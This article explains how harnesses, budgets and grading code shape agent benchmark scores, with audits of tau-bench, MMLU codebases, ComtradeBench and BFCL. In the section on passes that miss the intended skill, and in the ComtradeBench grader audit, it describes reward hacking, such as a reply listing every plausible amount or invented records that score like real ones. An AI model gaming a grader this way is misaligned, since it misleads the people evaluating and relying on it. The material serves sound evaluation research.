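# Benchmark scores of LLM-based decision systems: how to tell the model's contribution from the harness and the grading code

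## What goes into a benchmark score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Companies that sell language models, or products built on them, publish benchmark scores with each release, and customers use the scores to choose between products. Most of the benchmarks these companies now advertise involve tools and long chains of steps, so the scores depend on a good deal of software besides the model. People usually credit the model alone, as in "this model gets 75% on that benchmark".

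The main piece of that software is the harness, which builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, retries after errors, checks results and decides when to stop. Many papers call it a scaffold. An agent is a model that works in a harness over several steps and uses tools. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, represents an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness. It lists six jobs for the harness: supplying observations, managing what stays in the prompt, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and verifying the work.

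Two more programs run outside the agent. The test runner sets up the tasks, starts the agent and collects its output. The grader, which can be code, a set of tests or a second model acting as judge, turns that output into a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* and many other texts call the test runner an "evaluation harness", but it is separate from the harness the agent works in.

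### One task from start to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), usually spelled tau-bench, is a test of customer-service agents that includes all these parts. Its airline half has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. In one example, a customer wants to change a basic-economy flight. The airline's policy does not allow that, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel the ticket and book a new one.

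The test runner loads the database and starts a second language model, which plays the customer from an instruction that the agent never sees. The harness puts the policy document into the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and adds descriptions of 13 tools, six of which can change the database. Then the simulated customer makes a request. At each turn, the model being tested either writes a message or calls a tool. The harness passes the message to the customer or runs the tool, adds the reply or result to the conversation, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the customer sends a stop signal or the agent reaches its limit of 30 actions.

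The grader then compares the final database with the one that the task's writers worked out in advance, and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. The run passes only if both checks succeed, so it fails if the agent tells the customer that the booking was made but the booking is not in the database.

| Point in the run | What code fixes | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
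| Prompt | Policy text, tool descriptions | Nothing |
| Payment | The tool rejects a payment method missing from the customer's profile | Which valid method to enter |
| Baggage | The tool takes whatever number it receives | How many bags the customer must pay for, given membership and cabin |
| Basic-economy request | Which tools exist | Whether to refuse, and what to offer instead |
| End of the run | The 30-action limit, the customer's stop signal | Whether to hand over to a human |
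| Score | The comparison of databases, the search for facts | Nothing |

A developer can move decisions between the last two columns. Suppose the airline caps refunds at $100. The developer can write the cap into the policy text and rely on the model to follow it, or write it into the refund tool, which then rejects anything larger. The second system will probably pass more refund tasks, but its model will decide less. Anthropic sketches a refund task that puts the cap in the grader, which fails any run that pays out more than 100. A buyer can't tell from the pass rate alone which of these designs was used.

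The grader can also wrongly pass or wrongly fail an agent. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the policy by changing an order without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass. Anthropic describes the reverse case in a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, the successor to tau-bench. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the task's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's writers had foreseen, but the grader marked it as a failure.

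### Attempts, budgets and pairings

The pass rate is the share of tasks that the grader accepts, on one attempt each unless someone states otherwise. The number of attempts matters a great deal. If an agent succeeds in *c* out of *n* runs of a task, Yao and colleagues estimate two quantities, averaging each over all tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

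Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds three times in four has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. On tau-bench's retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed more than 60% on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

A system's budget is the time, tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), steps, attempts and machine resources it may use on a task. Budgets vary even between runs of the same benchmark. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) reports runs on the airline tasks of τ²-bench with a limit of 100 turns and two extra tools for communicating with the user. This setup is reasonable to study, but its pass rate is not comparable with one from a standard run.

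Researchers have two basic ways to separate the model's effect from the harness's. They can use a locked harness, which is the same for every model they compare, or do a harness swap, which runs the same model on the same tasks in a different harness. Neither divides the score neatly into a model part and a harness part, because some of the score can depend on the pairing, which is called an interaction. For example, when Yao and colleagues deleted the airline policy from the prompt in tau-bench, GPT-4o lost about two thirds of its score, falling from 33.2% to 10.8%, while the weaker GPT-3.5 lost about a tenth, falling from 10.8% to 9.6%.

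Some passes do not reflect the skill that the benchmark is meant to measure. In a harness leak, answers or hidden tests reach the model through the harness. This would happen in tau-bench if the harness passed the model the whole task file, which contains both the customer's instruction and the correct database changes. In a model shortcut, also known as reward hacking, the model satisfies the grader without doing the task. Tau-bench's grader checks for required figures anywhere in the agent's messages, so a reply that listed every plausible amount would satisfy that check. In contamination, the tasks or answers were in the model's training data, which is possible for tau-bench because its tasks are public. An investigator usually needs the trace, the step-by-step record of prompts, tool calls and outputs, to tell these cases from genuine passes.

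### The MMLU discrepancy of 2023

Scores depended on the surrounding code well before agents became common, even on tests with no tools or multiple steps. One such test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, each with four options. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's model LLaMA scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that the company then ran the same models through three public codebases for the same questions. One came from MMLU's creators at Berkeley, one from Stanford's HELM project, and one from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, whose code produced the leaderboard's scores.

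| Model | Berkeley code | HELM code | EleutherAI code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The prompts differed in small ways. EleutherAI's left out the opening line that names the subject and put "Choices" before the options, and both HELM's and EleutherAI's put "Question" before the question. The codebases also extracted the answer differently. Berkeley's code took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability, even if the model would have produced some other word. HELM's code let the model produce its most likely continuation and marked anything but the right letter as wrong. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the complete answers, letter and text together.

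Extraction probably caused more of the difference than the prompt did, but Hugging Face did not vary the two separately, so its results cannot show exactly how much each contributed. The two codebases that scored only the answer letter agreed to within about two and a half points on all eight models tested, while EleutherAI's, which scored the full answer text, was the outlier. The error also varied by model, so subtracting a constant would not correct it. EleutherAI's code scored LLaMA-65B about 15 points lower than the other two did and GPT-NeoX-20B seven points higher. The other two scored GPT-NeoX-20B near 25%, the score expected from guessing. EleutherAI's code even ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B.

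EleutherAI soon changed its code to match the original, but the practice that had caused the problem continued. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for still reporting MMLU scores with non-standard prompting, and gave Google's launch of Gemini Ultra as an example.

### The benchmarks and who runs them

A handful of benchmarks come up again and again in this field:

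- SWE-bench Verified: 500 real problem reports from Python software projects, which people checked for clarity and solvability. A fix passes if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks nothing else.
- SWE-bench Pro: a harder relative, with problems that need large changes across several files.
- Terminal-Bench: technical jobs at a computer's command line, such as building a Linux kernel or training a model.
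- GAIA: questions for a general assistant that take web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning, each with one short answer.
- tau-bench: the retail and airline conversations described above.
- CORE-Bench: tasks in which an agent reproduces the results of a published scientific paper from its code and data.

Benchmark scores reach the public through three kinds of leaderboard. One is the vendor-reported table, for which the company selling the model runs the test and usually picks the harness and budget. To test an earlier version of its Muse Spark model on SWE-bench Verified, Meta built its own harness with two tools, averaged 15 attempts per problem, and repaired the tests for three tasks. Each choice is defensible, but readers know about them only because Meta disclosed them.

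A leaderboard can also take submissions from developers. The main list for SWE-bench Verified has accepted everything from simple loops to systems that make many attempts and review them, so it ranks whole systems rather than models alone. A mark on the SWE-bench site shows which runs the benchmark's own team performed or checked. The team had originally wanted to compare models, so it added a "Bash Only" leaderboard, where every model runs in the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent.

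That second board is independently run, meaning that a body that did not build the models tests them. Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL, 2025), another independent board, tested 14 models on the 50 tau-bench airline tasks in a single harness. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% and OpenAI's o3 passed 20%. An independent board doesn't necessarily fix the harness, though. HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* board lists harness and model in separate columns, so readers can at least see what they are comparing.

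### Three readings of one number

The original tau-bench paper reports a score of 35.2% for GPT-4o on the airline tasks. As a system score, this means that GPT-4o, with the paper's policy prompt and tools and up to 30 actions, passed the grader's checks on about a third of the tasks. An honest run is enough evidence for that. To treat the figure as a model score, a measure of GPT-4o's ability to handle airline rules, we also need some reason to think that another sensible harness would have given a similar result.

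An airline's customers usually care about how the agent will do in use. For a score to support a claim about that, the tasks must resemble the airline's own, the simulated customers must behave like real ones, and the product must have the same harness and settings as the test. Vendors do not always promise the same harness and settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the release notes for its GPT-6 model, warns that the company's test setup may give slightly different output from the ChatGPT that people use, because the system prompts and tools differ.

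### September 2026

Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models in the first days of September 2026. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) presents it as an attempt to keep pace with the other three. Yet Muse Spark 1.3 had the highest published score of the three models compared here on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks, with 75.4% against 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 67.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, objected that these scores did not come from one controlled experiment.

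The companies' own documents bear this out. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page compares the model with older rivals, and neither GPT-6 Astra nor Fable 5.1 appears on it. OpenAI's table leaves out Muse Spark. The ranking exists only if a reader stitches the tables together, and the setups behind them are hard to match:

- Meta ran its model in mini-SWE-agent at its highest reasoning setting and copied the rivals' scores from DeepSWE's public board, according to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026). Muse Spark itself was not on that board, which Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes as running every model in mini-SWE-agent, four times over.
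- OpenAI reports the best score at any reasoning setting, and names no harness for DeepSWE.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives an average over five trials, again without naming the harness, and argues that the hidden tests failed some valid solutions.

Muse Spark's lead over GPT-6 Astra is about one and a half tasks out of 113. Its lead over Fable 5.1 is about nine tasks, but even that is less solid than it looks, because the same companies report very different scores for a single model. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Claude Opus 5 scores 26.9% according to Anthropic, its developer, and 50.3% according to Meta. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Opus 5 scores 75.4% according to Anthropic, 68.3% according to Meta and 70.2% according to OpenAI. The OSWorld scores differ partly because OpenAI used a subset of tasks that work offline and, as OpenAI notes, Anthropic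 had modified some tasks and their grading. Marie suspects that the AutomationBench scores differ because of version, harness, tools, budget or scoring, but the published tables don't show which.

The third reading also had a problem, because Meta's top setting was still in safety testing at launch and customers could not buy the configuration that scored 75.4%. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave the version customers could buy 61 on its general index, behind Fable 5.1 at 66. That index covers much more than programming, so it does not overturn the DeepSWE ranking, but it was a better guide than Meta's 75.4% for a customer choosing between the two models that week.

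## When a score can be credited to the model

A score is evidence about a model only if the model's own choices produced it. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, turned this into a condition that anyone with access to the harness and the grader can check. They write a score as $S(m, c, j)$, the result that model *m* gets in harness *c* from grader *j*. A leaderboard that compares models fixes one harness, $c_0$, and one grader, $j_0$, and publishes $S(m, c_0, j_0)$ for each model. Readers then treat the score as a property of the model alone.

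Using the same harness and grader for every model makes the comparison fair, but the result may still depend little on the models.

### Who makes the decisions

The first of the paper's two propositions assumes that the harness makes every decision that affects the outcome, and that the model only fills in blanks in a template. It also assumes that the grader checks only the form of the submission and the agent's own account of its work. Under these assumptions, any two models that can fill in the blanks get the same score, and nobody can infer anything about either model from the scores.

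The other proposition assumes the reverse, that the model makes all the decisions that matter and the grader gives a higher score whenever the work is more correct. If two models then score differently under identical conditions, they must have behaved differently, because nothing else varied.

The harness matters more than the grader in the first argument. If the harness makes every decision, all the models submit the same work, and even a perfect grader has to score them equally. A bad grader makes the scores wrong, but not necessarily equal. The second argument supports only a claim about how the models behaved in one harness on one set of tasks, which is narrower than what most people mean by capability. Model output is also partly random, so a difference in a single run may be luck.

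Zhang and colleagues derive a test from this. Let $D_{\text{claimed}}$ be the decisions that a benchmark claims to measure and $D_{\text{model}}$ the decisions that its harness leaves to the model. Reading the score as a model score requires that

$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$$

A benchmark can fairly be said to test whether models respect refund limits if the airline's $100 refund cap is in the policy text, but not if the cap is in the refund tool. According to the paper, the only two repairs are to take the cap out of the tool, so that the model has to apply it, or to keep the tool and call the result a system score.

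A score can be credited to the model only if the model has a decision to make, it chooses differently at least some of the time, and its choice affects the result. If the choice never varies or doesn't affect the result, the decision adds nothing to the score, and more runs won't change that.

Calling the result a system score has no drawback, and there is evidence that it is a sounder claim. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how consistent the rankings on nine agent benchmarks would be if the evaluations were repeated. On a scale from 0 to 1, consistency was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of model and harness pairs, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of models alone, which would also have to hold when the harness changed. Some researchers already label their results this way. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes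 how often a run degenerates, one of its measures, as a property of the agent and the simulator together, not of the model alone.

### ComtradeBench

The paper's main evidence comes from ComtradeBench, which some of the same researchers had built earlier. An agent has to download trade records page by page from a simulated data service, clean them, and submit them with a short description and a log of its work. The service is designed to reject requests that come too quickly, return server errors, repeat rows, shuffle pages between requests and mix summary rows into the data. Ten tasks cover these faults separately and in combination. The agent has three tools, which read the task, fetch a page and submit the result.

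A program generates all the data from a task name and a seed, a number that fixes the random choices. Anyone with the seed can therefore regenerate the exact list of correct records.

Zhang and colleagues compare three harnesses for the same tools:

- L0 is the original production harness. It retries after errors, removes duplicates, drops summary rows, works through all the pages, and assembles and submits the file. The model fills in a few slots, such as which query to run.
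- L1 handles the paging and writes the file. The model makes one decision, which is whether to retry or skip a page after an error.
- L2 leaves everything to the model, including writing out the cleaned records in the final submission.

L1 was useless for comparing models. No model chose to skip in any of the 120 runs, so the one decision L1 isolated had no effect on any model's score.

### A script with no model

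The original leaderboard used L0 and included a rule-based script with no language model. The project's release page, *ComtradeBench*, lists the script at 96.8 out of 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Moonshot's V1-128k, which the page calls Kimi, both scored 97.5, and their scores matched on each of the ten tasks. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored 97.2.

In an earlier text also titled *ComtradeBench*, MateFin took the script's score of 96.8 as confirmation that the environment was "well-calibrated and solvable". The score does show that the tasks are solvable, but it also shows that an agent could earn almost full marks without a model. The two leading models could therefore have added at most the 0.7 points by which they beat the script. Even those points may have had little to do with the data. Where an earlier Kimi model beat the script, MateFin attributed the advantage to its more informative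 logs.

The models' average scores did differ somewhat, though. GPT-5 averaged 93.2 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 89.3, both below the script. One task, in which faults multiply as the agent makes progress, accounted for nearly all of Llama's gap to the leaders and about half of GPT-5's. Llama's scores on that task ranged from 18.7 to 97.5 between runs. So the models did affect some scores at L0, and the paper's description of them as "previously indistinguishable" is too strong. The exact ties come from narrower tests, such as the task with many pages, where Qwen2.5-7B and Llama matched each other's score on every seed.

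A no-model baseline like this is cheap, and few other checks tell a reader so much about a benchmark. A high baseline need not sink the benchmark if the tasks fall into categories. Hendriks (2026), in *MetroLLM-Bench*, tested models as the decision-making part of a ticket machine for metro passengers, and wrote a script that calls the route planner and fare calculator in a fixed order. The script scored 77.1 overall, against 92.0 for the best model, and it beat three of the ranked models. The breakdown is more informative:

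| Category | Script's score |
|---|---|
| Routing | 93.5 |
| Fares | 91.7 |
| Policy changes | 73.3 |
| Accessibility | 69.7 |
| Several complications at once | 68.9 |
| Opening hours and other timing | 52.1 |

A high routing score is weak evidence of a model's ability here, because the tools do the routing. The timing and accessibility tasks leave much more for the model to decide, and the leading models' scores differ by at least 13 points on both. In other fields, models do far better than scripts. For example, *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark in which agents investigate simulated cyberattacks, found that language-model agents significantly outperformed fixed playbooks.

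### A grader that checked form

The largest part of ComtradeBench's grader, worth 30 points out of 100, compared the number of rows an agent submitted with the number it had declared. The code never compared the records with the real ones, although MateFin describes this part as a check that all the expected rows are present with correct values. Another part, worth 15 points, rewarded agents for logging a retry.

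To see how much this mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran the unmodified grader on three prepared submissions for a task with 2,345 records. The correct records and 2,345 invented records in the right format both scored 0.987 out of 1. An empty file with a tidy description and log scored 0.648. In a related test, they submitted correct records with a description that contradicted them, and the score fell by 0.398.

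The release page includes an example of this from ordinary use, although it does not interpret the result that way. *ComtradeBench* reports that a Kimi model with room for about 8,000 tokens of conversation got 0 of the 15 points for handling faults on two tasks, while a version with room for 128,000 tokens got 12. The harness retried the failed requests in both versions, but in the smaller one the record of the retries dropped out of the conversation before it reached the log.

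The replacement grader compares the submitted records with the correct ones and computes F1, a standard measure that combines precision *P*, the share of submitted rows that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of correct records that the agent submitted:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An agent that submits only correct rows but misses a third of the records has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8. Duplicates and summary rows count as errors.

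### Changing the harness and the grader together

Zhang and colleagues then ran seven models on the task with duplicate rows, using five seeds, at both L0 and L2. Both graders scored every run.

At L0, all seven models submitted byte-identical files. The old grader therefore gave them all 0.987, and the better grader gave them all 1.000. The 1.000 is an accurate score for the harness. The table shows the L2 results.

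| Model | Old grader | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

The old grader spread the models out here, but the spread is hard to interpret. Four models submitted perfect data and scored between 0.768 and 0.948, while Llama scored 0.523 without submitting any correct records. The old grader never scored a model with worse data above one with better data, so the paper's claim that it misorders the models is a little strong. But it gave different scores to models whose data was equally correct, and it shrank most of the real differences. The models separate by the correctness of their data only when both the harness and the grader change, and even then four of them tie at the top because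 the task is too easy for them.

A larger experiment tested eight models on five tasks, with ten seeds per task, using L2 and the F1 grader. The table gives each model's average and worst results over its 50 runs.

| Model | Mean F1 | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.974 | 0.824 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.943 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0.000 |
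| GPT-4o mini | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that the worst run matters more than the average to a company that has to clean up after failures, and that ranking models by their worst run changes the order. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 have almost the same average score, but Haiku never did badly and GPT-5 once submitted nothing of value.

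One bad run in 50 is weak evidence, however, because a model that fails completely 2% of the time would still have about a 36% chance of getting through 50 runs without such a failure. GPT-5 also had to run at its provider's default randomness, while Haiku ran at the least random setting. The average of the worst fifth of runs is a more stable measure, and Haiku still leads on it, 0.799 to 0.720. But GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.9 in 72% of its runs, compared with 60% for Haiku, so which is more reliable depends on how much a bad failure matters.

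GPT-4o's failures show that a task may not test what its name suggests, even after both repairs. It scored zero on six of its ten attempts at the duplicates task, so the researchers ran that task 30 times and read the transcripts. GPT-4o began every run by requesting page 0, although the service numbers its pages from 1. The service rejected the request with a message that carried the same "retry" flag as a temporary fault. In 14 runs GPT-4o eventually tried page 1 and then submitted perfect data. In the other 16 it repeated the same request between four and nine times, gave up, and submitted an empty file with an honest note. It removed the duplicates correctly every time it had any rows to work on, so for GPT-4o the task measured recovery from a misleading error message.

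### A confirmed prediction that depended on the grader

The old grader also affected one of the team's own experiments. In June 2026 they preregistered a prediction that agents would do worse when faults built up during a run than when faults stayed constant at the same average level. They would count it as confirmed if at least one leading reasoning model showed the effect.

In their first attempt, they used L1 instead of the harness they had registered and found no effect. They then ran the registered version, with L2 and the old grader, on three models with 20 pairs of runs each. Llama and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear effect. GPT-5 scored 0.011 lower under mounting faults, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.023 and a *p*-value of 0.034. This result confirmed the prediction under the registered rule.

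When Zhang and colleagues scored the same GPT-5 runs by F1, the difference disappeared. GPT-5 had submitted equally correct data under both conditions, so the effect came entirely from parts of the old grader that don't depend on the data. One *p*-value of 0.034 among three models would have been weak support anyway. The researchers had followed good practice, but without changing the grader they would have published a false conclusion about how models respond to stress.

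In a later, exploratory experiment, the researchers limited the number of requests and tightened the limit partway through the runs with mounting faults. All three models then retrieved fewer records under mounting faults, with drops of 0.046 to 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a script that always retried, the drop was 0.096. The loss therefore came mainly from the request limit itself, and the models' decisions if anything reduced it.

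### The audits of tau-bench and BFCL

ComtradeBench failed on both harness and grader. To see whether other benchmarks do too, Zhang and colleagues first tested tau-bench's grader on recorded runs released by its makers. A passing run scored 1, but the score fell to 0 when they corrupted one database change or replaced a required answer with a wrong one, while leaving the form of the run intact. On this test, tau-bench's grader responds to the substance of a run, although an agent that does nothing still passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

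They then ran three models on 15 retail tasks in each of the four harnesses that come with tau-bench. The harnesses present the same tools in different ways. For instance, the few-shot harness adds worked examples, and the ReAct harness has the model write out its reasoning before each action.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
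| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score was 0.267 lower, or four tasks out of 15, with ReAct than with the tool-calling harness. Its ranking also changed, from a tie with Sonnet in the Act harness to last place in ReAct.

The evidence about rankings is weaker than it sounds. Sonnet is first or joint first in every row, but GPT-4o came last in ReAct by only one task, and Sonnet's tool-calling score rose by two tasks, from 0.733 to 0.867, when the run was repeated with the same settings. The difference between the best and worst harness is not statistically significant for any of the three models, and the paper presents the figures only as estimates. The most convincing pattern is that all three models did worst in ReAct.

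These results don't fit the ownership condition neatly either. All four harnesses leave the customer-service decisions to the model and differ mainly in how the model sees its tools and must write its actions. Zhang and colleagues still record tau-bench as failing on ownership because its scores change with the harness, though they acknowledge that they transferred no decisions from harness to model on that benchmark. A simpler reading is that a benchmark can leave every relevant decision to the model and still produce scores that depend on the harness. If so, a general claim about the model needs results from several harnesses, however the benchmark divides up the decisions.

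The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model can write a correct call to a piece of software. The audit of BFCL covered only one of its graders, which compares the call with a specification and does not run it. The researchers gave this grader 400 tasks with five prepared answers each, one correct and four wrong in different ways. It passed all the correct answers and rejected all the wrong ones. This supports the claim that a passing model writes calls that match the specification, but does not show whether the calls would work.

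A test of this kind takes the benchmark's own answers as correct, so it cannot find mistakes in them. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts read full traces instead and disagreed with the official verdict on 40 of 200 tasks from a recent version of BFCL and 11 of 112 from the retail part of τ²-bench. Correctness can also have several parts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of graders on τ²-bench, separates whether the agent handled the task, respected the policy, and was right to commit to an action. A grader may track one of these well and another badly, so the condition that a grader must track correctness needs to specify which kind.

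### One artificial benchmark and a lot of copying

Most of the argument rests on ComtradeBench, a single artificial data-extraction benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built and later audited themselves. They had fixed its harness, grader and leaderboard before they formed the hypothesis, so they did not design it to fail. But it was an obvious candidate for an audit because a script nearly matches the leading models on it, and it cannot show how common the problem is. Their wider survey suggests that the grading fault is unusual. Of nine benchmarks whose graders they ran or read, only ComtradeBench graded purely on form and self-reports, and six mainly checked outcomes.

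It is also debatable whether L2 is a better test of a model. At L2, the model has to submit its results by writing out every cleaned record, at about 54 tokens each. One task has 750 records, which would take around 40,000 tokens, but the limit was 6,000 for most models and 12,000 for reasoning models. Those limits capped the F1 score at 0.26 and 0.46, however good the model's decisions were. All six models that attempted the task averaged below 0.13, and the researchers left the task out of their main results.

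Llama's zeros have a similar cause. At L1, where the harness wrote the file, Llama retrieved about 83% of the records, the same as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At L2 it fetched rows and then submitted an empty file. Hendriks found a milder version of the problem in the ticket-machine tests, where Qwen3.8-27B scored 3.6 points below the older Qwen3.5-27B under a limit of 4,096 output tokens. Raising the limit to 16,384 recovered 1.7 of those points, because the newer model writes longer reasoning and had been running out of tokens.

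It is fair to test whether a model can copy records if the claim is that it can do a data job unaided. But few companies would build a product that way, since ordinary code removes duplicates perfectly and costs almost nothing to run. Someone buying a system to collect trade data would learn more from L0, where even Llama produced a perfect file on the duplicates task. For that buyer, the better fix is to keep the harness and report the result as a system score.

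## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

The tau-bench comparison by Zhang, Motaali and colleagues used only 15 tasks, too few to separate most harness effects from luck. Larger experiments use the same crossed design, in which every model runs in every harness on the same tasks. Swapping harnesses under a single model shows only how much that model's score changes, while a crossed design also lets researchers check whether a harness that helps one model helps the others.

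The arithmetic is clearest in a study of medical agents by Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), *MedicalHarness*. They write the score of model *m* in harness *h* on run *r* as

$$y_{mhr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhr}$$

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect α is how far one model's average is above or below μ, and the harness effect β is the same for one harness. The interaction γ is what a particular pairing of model and harness gains or loses beyond those two effects, and ε is the variation between runs of the same pairing. If every pairing has the same number of runs, we can square each term and average the squares to get four variances, in squared percentage points, that add up exactly to the total variance.

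### A three-by-three grid

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, applied the design to 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They chose three models that were almost level on a public coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, and built three harnesses:

- H1 (minimal) keeps the whole history in the prompt, passes on raw error messages and does not retry failed tools.
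- H2 (improved) compresses the history, offers fewer tools, retries after failures and explains errors in a fixed format.
- H3 (full) adds a self-check at every step, detects loops, validates the output and can roll back to an earlier state.

Each pairing ran twice, with at most 50 steps per task. The table gives the average pass rates.

| Model | H1 | H2 | H3 | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
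| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Harness average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The harness averages are 4.9 points below, 0.1 below and 5.1 above the overall average. The harness variance is the mean of the squares of these distances, 16.7. The model averages are 0.1 above, 0.9 above and 0.9 below the overall average, which gives a model variance of only 0.6.

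If the model and harness effects simply added up, with no interaction, GLM-5.1 in H3 would score 58.11 + 0.06 + 5.06, or about 63.2. It scored 65.5, 2.3 points higher. Across all nine pairings, the mean squared difference between the actual and predicted scores is 1.8. This figure includes noise as well as interaction, because the table gives averages over runs. The harness accounts for 88% of the total variance, which is about 19 squared points.

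The paper reports a different number, a ratio of 7.8 between harness variance and model variance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took the variance of each model's three scores (29.6 for GLM-5.1, 12.2 for GPT-5.4 and 13.7 for Kimi K2.6) and averaged them to get 18.5. They did the same for the three models within each harness and got 2.4. Both averages include an interaction variance of 1.8. Without it they would be 16.7 and 0.6, and the ratio would be about 30. Wang and colleagues prove that including the interaction can't change which average is larger, so the harness variance is still larger than the model variance. I wouldn't rely on either ratio, though, because a different 100 tasks could easily double or halve a model variance of 0.6.

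The design favours a large harness effect because it uses models chosen for being similar and harnesses built to differ. Leaving out the deliberately bare H1 cuts the harness variance from 16.7 to 6.7. Some of the remaining variance may come from the step limit. In the transcripts, runs in H1 often reached a plausible fix and then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke tests that had been passing.

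The six ranking reversals in the grid, out of nine possible, are weaker evidence. Three of them depend on Kimi's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in H2 or GLM's half-point lead over Kimi in H1. Half a point is one attempt out of 200. In the first run alone, two of these pairs tie, which leaves only three strict reversals. The second run has all six.

No pairing moved by more than one point between the two runs, which is also surprisingly close agreement. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified. With a fifth as many tasks, chance alone should roughly double that. Zhang, Xu and colleagues don't explain the close agreement, and it doesn't show how the models would rank on another 100 tasks. The grid is good evidence that all three models did better in H2 than in H1, and better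 again in H3.

### The binding constraint thesis

Zhang, Xu and colleagues use the grid to support their "binding constraint thesis", which is that on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, the harness often causes at least as much variation in scores as the model does. Most of their other evidence comes from uncontrolled comparisons of leaderboard scores.

Their reasoning comes from control theory. At each step, the model has only the context that the harness gives it, so recovering from an error depends on whether the harness detects the error and reports it back. They define three properties of a harness: stability (whether the run, on average, gets no further from its goal), context drift (how far the contents of the prompt move from the original task) and control lag (how many steps pass before the model receives information about an error). They measured none of these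 properties in the grid, so it tests their thesis without testing the control-theory reasoning behind it.

They answer four objections, one of which is that better models will soon manage without a harness. They reply that harnesses have become more elaborate as models have improved, and that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code, its coding harness, instead of removing them. This shows that developers still find harness work worthwhile, but its effect on scores could be shrinking.

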